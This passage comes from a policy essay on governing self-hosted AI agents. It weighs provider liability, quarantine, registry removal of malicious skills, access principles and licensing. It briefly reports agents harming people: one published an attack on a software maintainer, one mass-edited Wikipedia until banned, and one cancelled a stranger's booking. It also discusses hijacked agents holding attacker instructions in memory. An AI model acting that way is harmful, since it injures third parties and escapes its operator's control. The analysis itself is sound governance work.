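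Tews and Kolpakov (2026), in *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum*, see a gap in the governance of agent marketplaces and want a system for skills closer to the American one for reporting the harmful effects of medicines. Registries would have to disclose malicious packages, undergo audits and accept liability if they failed to act, and an organization would have the authority to coordinate removals. Such duties suit registries better than internet providers, because a registry can read a skill before distributing it. But even compulsory reports would miss many cases, because an operator may never learn that a skill stole their passwords, whereas patients usually notice when they fall ill.

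Some defenders of the open internet also want more control. Chris Riley, who has campaigned for net neutrality, argues that openness needs "a little of the right kind of friction". In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) doubts that filters will ever catch all the harmful software around agents, so he wants trustworthy institutions to vet software and list what is safe. His organization, the Data Transfer Initiative, runs a registry of this kind for services that handle personal data. But a list of approved software casts suspicion on everything else, a problem small developers already have with SmartScreen.

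### Would liable providers overreact?

The most common objection to liability is that providers would drop any customer who seemed risky. Suppose a provider earns $120 a year from each household, and one in 1,000 households with an agent will cause harm for which a court would award $200,000. These numbers are invented. The expected cost of serving each of these households is

$200,000 / 1,000 = $200

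a year, so the provider would lose $80 on each one. It might refuse to serve any of them, although 999 out of 1,000 had done nothing wrong. Losing the connection could cost a household far more than $120, but the provider would not bear that cost.

Lichtman and Posner replied that providers could charge risky customers more and that governments could subsidize internet access if too many people gave it up. They pointed out that restaurants bring customers to neighboring shops, yet nobody proposes exempting them from health inspections in return. Malware also drives people offline, and less selectively than a price increase aimed at careless users would. Their reply is good if the provider can tell who is careless, but with agents it mostly can't, so it would have to charge every known operator the same or spread the cost over all its customers.

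Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making a provider liable only if it ignored a specific, credible report. The provider would then have no reason to avoid operators in general. But it would have a reason to act on every report, including false ones, unless it also faced a penalty for wrongly disconnecting a customer.

Dourado (2012), in *Internet Security without Law*, objected that providers were already fighting malware without a legal duty. Networks mostly exchange traffic under unwritten agreements that either side can end at any time, so a network that tolerates criminals can lose its connections, as McColo did. Dourado thought liability would damage this system because engineers would have to consult lawyers before sharing information, and large networks might avoid small ones for fear of having to pay damages the small ones owed. He also estimated that storing a year of customers'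 traffic would cost $20 billion for the disks alone, although Lichtman and Posner had suggested cheaper options, such as keeping only summary data.

Later evidence gives little reason for confidence in voluntary action. Few providers had walled gardens when researchers tested the method against Mirai, and in 2026 engineers at small providers were still asking each other how to deal with Aisuru. Cutting off an entire network makes sense when its main customers are criminals, but nobody will do it to a large household provider over a few thousand infected television boxes. Dourado's point about information is stronger, because a provider that fears lawsuits may prefer not to receive reports. Lichtman and Posner's answer was to make providers liable for failing to keep adequate information as well.

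### Open systems and private rules

Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, called the internet and the personal computer "generative" because people with no credentials could write software for them and distribute it to millions without a gatekeeper's permission. OpenClaw, for example, might never have spread if Steinberger had first needed approval from an internet provider or app store, and people would have avoided its risks but also lost its benefits.

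But Zittrain accepted some intervention by intermediaries. He expected that if security kept getting worse, ordinary people would choose locked-down devices that ran only approved software. *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2008) repeats the warning that abuse of open systems would lead the public to demand a lockdown. He was therefore willing to let internet providers screen out viruses if that helped keep personal computers open. His test was whether a change did the least possible harm to people's ability to build new things. His reasoning supports early, narrow measures and counts against broad ones.

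Zittrain also worried that a few companies with motives other than security would end up deciding which software is safe. He suggested a public-interest organization to label programs, and a display showing how many computers ran a program and how satisfied their users were. Users would have reason to be cautious about a program that was suddenly popular but hadn't existed a week earlier. OpenClaw would have set off that warning in January 2026, which seems about right, since a cautious user would have waited while researchers found the first serious flaws. Attackers could try to inflate a program's popularity with fake users, so the display would need some protection against that.

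Private rules can also replace public ones that voters have rejected. The Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill that would have given copyright and trademark owners more power over websites, failed after a mass online protest in January 2012. Tusikov's *Chokepoints* found that a small group of corporations then put much of it into practice through secret, informal agreements. *Internet Firms as Global Regulators* reports that officials from the United States, Britain and the European Commission had pressed internet companies to accept them. *Revenue Chokepoints* describes how PayPal, Visa and MasterCard stopped serving sites that sold counterfeit goods. Because so few companies handle payments, this could leave a site without income.

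Dourado and Tusikov both describe informal agreements between companies, but Dourado sees them as a strength and Tusikov as a danger. Much depends on who is cut off. A network that loses a connection usually knows which company ended it and can negotiate. A shop owner cut off under a secret agreement may not even know which rule applied, and a hobbyist with an agent would be in the same position. Tusikov's evidence is also a problem for people who oppose any legal duty, because even without a law, governments can ask companies to block things, and the people affected may have no right of appeal.

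Several companies that could restrict self-hosted agents have a conflict of interest because they sell agents themselves. Some also control the technical standards that agents use. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used format for connecting agents to outside tools. The foundation that oversees MCP limits its top membership tier to eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and these eight choose all but one member of its governing board. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the protocol's leaders could favor their employers' products or block features that would help competitors, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this power.

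### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues start from the interests of the person using the agent. Five of the six authors are academics and the other works for Imbue, an AI company. They propose three principles for websites and platforms:

- **Delegation.** A person who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent that has authenticated itself. Choosing an agent is like choosing a browser, as long as the agent stays within the person's instructions and rights.
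- **Transparency.** Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and the person they act for, but where that person could have visited anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody authorized it.
- **Proportional restriction.** A platform should restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, which it can show through past incidents, audits or realistic tests. The restriction has to address that risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm.

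Under the third principle, preventing fraud, avoiding server overload or protecting other people's privacy can justify a restriction, but keeping out competitors can't. The proposed test for such a motive, borrowed from competition law, is whether the restriction would make economic sense for the company if it did not exclude rivals.

The principles give a sensible but incomplete answer in the matplotlib case. Anyone may propose code to the project, so an agent acting on someone's behalf presumptively may too. The maintainers could still reserve a task for human newcomers, because Pattison and colleagues accept that some spaces may exclude agents for a specific reason. GitHub could remove the attack on Shambaugh without banning other agents. But requiring MJ Rathbun to show only that somebody had authorized it would not have helped Shambaugh find the operator. A sealed record of the operator's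 identity that a court could open would better protect both the operator's privacy and Shambaugh's interest in finding them.

Platforms object that they own their servers and should decide who uses them. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site. They concede that American competition law generally doesn't require a company to help its rivals, but they want lawmakers to change the rules for agents. Platforms have told them that an agent answering one request can produce 20 times as much traffic as a person. Pattison and colleagues would allow restrictions based on the extra traffic, but note that most AI traffic comes from programs collecting training data, which the delegation principle doesn't protect.

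Another objection is that agents could overwhelm communities that depend on volunteers. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia and created new articles until volunteers banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles. Their response to the danger of autonomous agents is less convincing. They say they defend only agents that have authenticated credentials and act within their authority, but the operator of a self-hosted agent decides whether it has credentials and how much authority it has.

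### How far the botnet precedent applies

Quarantine worked against botnets partly because of several conditions that had little to do with technology. The table shows whether each condition holds for each of the four ways an agent can come to do harm.

| Condition | Botnet | Hijacked agent | Malicious component | Operator who intends harm | Harm the operator didn't intend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
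| People agree that it is harmful | Yes | Yes | Usually | For attacks on computers; less often for speech | Often not |
| The owner wants it gone | Usually | Usually | Usually | No | Wants the harm to stop and the agent to keep working |
| There is a reliable signal | Often | If it attacks others or contacts a known command server | Often in code, less often in instructions | If the attack shows in network traffic | Rarely |
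| There is a workable remedy | Restart or clean the device | Reinstall, check the memory files and change passwords | Remove it from the registry and from each machine | A ban or a legal case | New instructions or fewer permissions |
| Reports come from a neutral source | Yes, such as Shadowserver | Possibly the same organizations | Researchers, many of whom sell security products | Victims, the police or a court | Mostly victims |
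| Somebody will pay | Only some providers | Unclear | The registry, up to a point | The police, for serious crimes | Unclear |

The precedent applies best to hijacked agents. They are harder to clean up than Mirai infections, however, because a provider might release a customer from quarantine while the agent's memory still contains the attacker's instructions.

Malicious components also meet most of the conditions at the registry, but not at the internet provider. Cleaning up installed copies still depends on operators, most of whom would presumably cooperate.

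The precedent does not work for an operator who intends harm and would lie to get out of quarantine. The provider could refuse to accept the operator's word, but the operator could then move the agent to a rented server. Only the technical part of the precedent still applies, since a provider can block a flood attack while the police look for the person behind it.

Policing by intermediaries fails in a different way when nobody intended the harm. The agent that canceled a stranger's gym reservation sent a request that the booking system accepted, so no outside organization would have had anything to report. The gym could prevent this without anyone policing agents by letting members cancel only their own bookings, which would also stop a dishonest person.

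Even botnets never fully met the last condition, which is largely why few providers set up a quarantine system. If a law gave providers the same job for agents without funding it, the result would probably be the same, or providers would do the job cheaply and badly.

### The cost of adding security later

Bucknall and colleagues argue that security becomes harder to add as more people depend on a system, which is a reason for governments not to wait for more evidence of harm. Encrypted web connections were ready by the late 1990s, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use them by default. A system for verifying domain name lookups dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. In both cases, the technology worked, but each website or network had to pay for a change that mostly helped if others made it too.

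MCP already has similar problems. One study found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested that used MCP's original sign-in method. MCP's developers chose a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so existing programs would still work. In April 2026, OX Security showed that attackers who could alter a program's MCP settings could run their own commands on the computer. One proposed fix would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic, which created MCP, said developers who use MCP were responsible for protecting those settings.

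OpenClaw could have the same problem. Its sandbox is off by default, and the longer it stays off, the more skills and personal set-ups will depend on free access to the whole machine. This is a good reason to change the default soon, and also a reason to agree early on how agents identify themselves to websites.

The argument has limits, which Bucknall and colleagues largely acknowledge. They show that the conditions for a growing security deficit exist in MCP, but they did not measure whether it has one. Many weaknesses, including prompt injection, have no reliable fix to adopt early. Models also change every few months, so a rule written around today's weaknesses could soon be out of date.

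The history of web encryption is more useful as a guide to method. Bucknall and colleagues credit its spread to free certificates, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a rule requiring American federal websites to use it. Browser makers played an important part without blocking anyone. The equivalent for agents would be free security checks, safer defaults and purchasing rules for government agencies. None of these requires an internet provider to look for agents in its customers' traffic.

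### Four possible designs

Dourado draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. Two features of lasting arrangements are penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offense and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. The designs below follow that pattern, requiring more evidence and stronger safeguards for more intrusive measures. The exact time limits are a matter of judgment.

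| Design | Evidence needed | Appeal | Time limit | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A recent scan that shows an exposed agent or a known serious flaw | A reply that corrects a mistake and stops further notices | Notices stop when a new scan finds the problem fixed | Notices sent, problems fixed and mistakes |
| Quarantine of compromised machines | Signs of an attack in progress or of an attacker's control, from a source that the provider can check | A person who can restore the connection the same day | Ends after clean-up; a person reviews it every 24 hours | Quarantines, their length, wrongful cases and repeat infections |
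| Removal of malicious components | Harmful code or instructions that a second reviewer can confirm | A reviewer who did not make the first decision | A suspected component stays hidden for up to seven days before a final decision | Each removal, with the affected versions and the reason |
| General license or blocklist | Proof of serious, widespread harm that narrower measures have failed to stop | An independent tribunal or court | Expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it | The full list, the reason for each entry and the harm to lawful users |

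#### Notice only

A notice takes little effort to send, does little damage if it is wrong, and leaves the decision to the operator. Emailed notices have got many people to close open services, and an exposed gateway is a similar problem. Hosting firms should send most of these notices, since they host most of the exposed agents that scans find. Requiring them to forward credible reports would be modest enough to justify now, because they would not have to monitor anything and the scanning organization would do most of the work.

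Some operators will ignore the notice because they want the gateway open. If the agent requires a password and has the latest updates, that should be their choice.

#### Quarantine of compromised machines

Quarantine is justified when an agent is attacking other computers, whether or not the operator knows about it. A provider should try a narrower block first if one would stop the attack. The provider also needs staff who can answer appeals quickly. Public money could pay for these staff, much as Lichtman and Posner wanted subsidies to keep people online if liability raised prices.

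An exposed gateway or an insulting article should not be enough to justify a quarantine. The provider can't judge the article, and a household shouldn't lose its connection because a stranger might break in. The provider should be liable for inaction only if it ignores a report that meets the evidence standard, and it should compensate customers it wrongly quarantines. Otherwise it would have a financial reason to quarantine too many customers or too few.

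#### Removal of malicious components

A binding duty is easiest to justify for registries because they can inspect everything they distribute. The reporting rules that Tews and Kolpakov propose would also let outsiders check how long malicious skills stay available, which ClawHub's totals don't show.

The main risk is that "malicious" comes to include skills that are merely unwelcome. A skill that books flights on an airline's site may annoy the airline without harming the person who installs it. Registries should publish separate categories for malware, skills meant to harm other people, and skills that break a company's terms of service. The duty should cover only the first two. Small volunteer registries may also need more time and free scanning tools, because otherwise the duty could leave only large companies able to run a registry.

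#### A general license or blocklist

A licensing scheme would require operators to register before running an agent, and intermediaries would refuse unlicensed agents. Its best feature is that a victim like Shambaugh could find out whom to sue.

A registration requirement would mostly bind people who already follow rules, and the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun would have had little reason to register. Websites would have to enforce the requirement by checking every visitor. Platforms could offer victims much of the same benefit by keeping a sealed record of who runs each account that posts automatically, and opening it only under a court order.

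A blocklist of particular agent programs would be no easier to enforce, because operators can rename and modify open-source software. International enforcement would harm more innocent people. To combat malware, Lichtman and Posner suggested that a group of countries could refuse internet traffic from states with weak rules and from any state that would not join the boycott. A similar boycott over agents would cut off millions of people who had never used one, while operators inside the group could keep running copies already on their computers.
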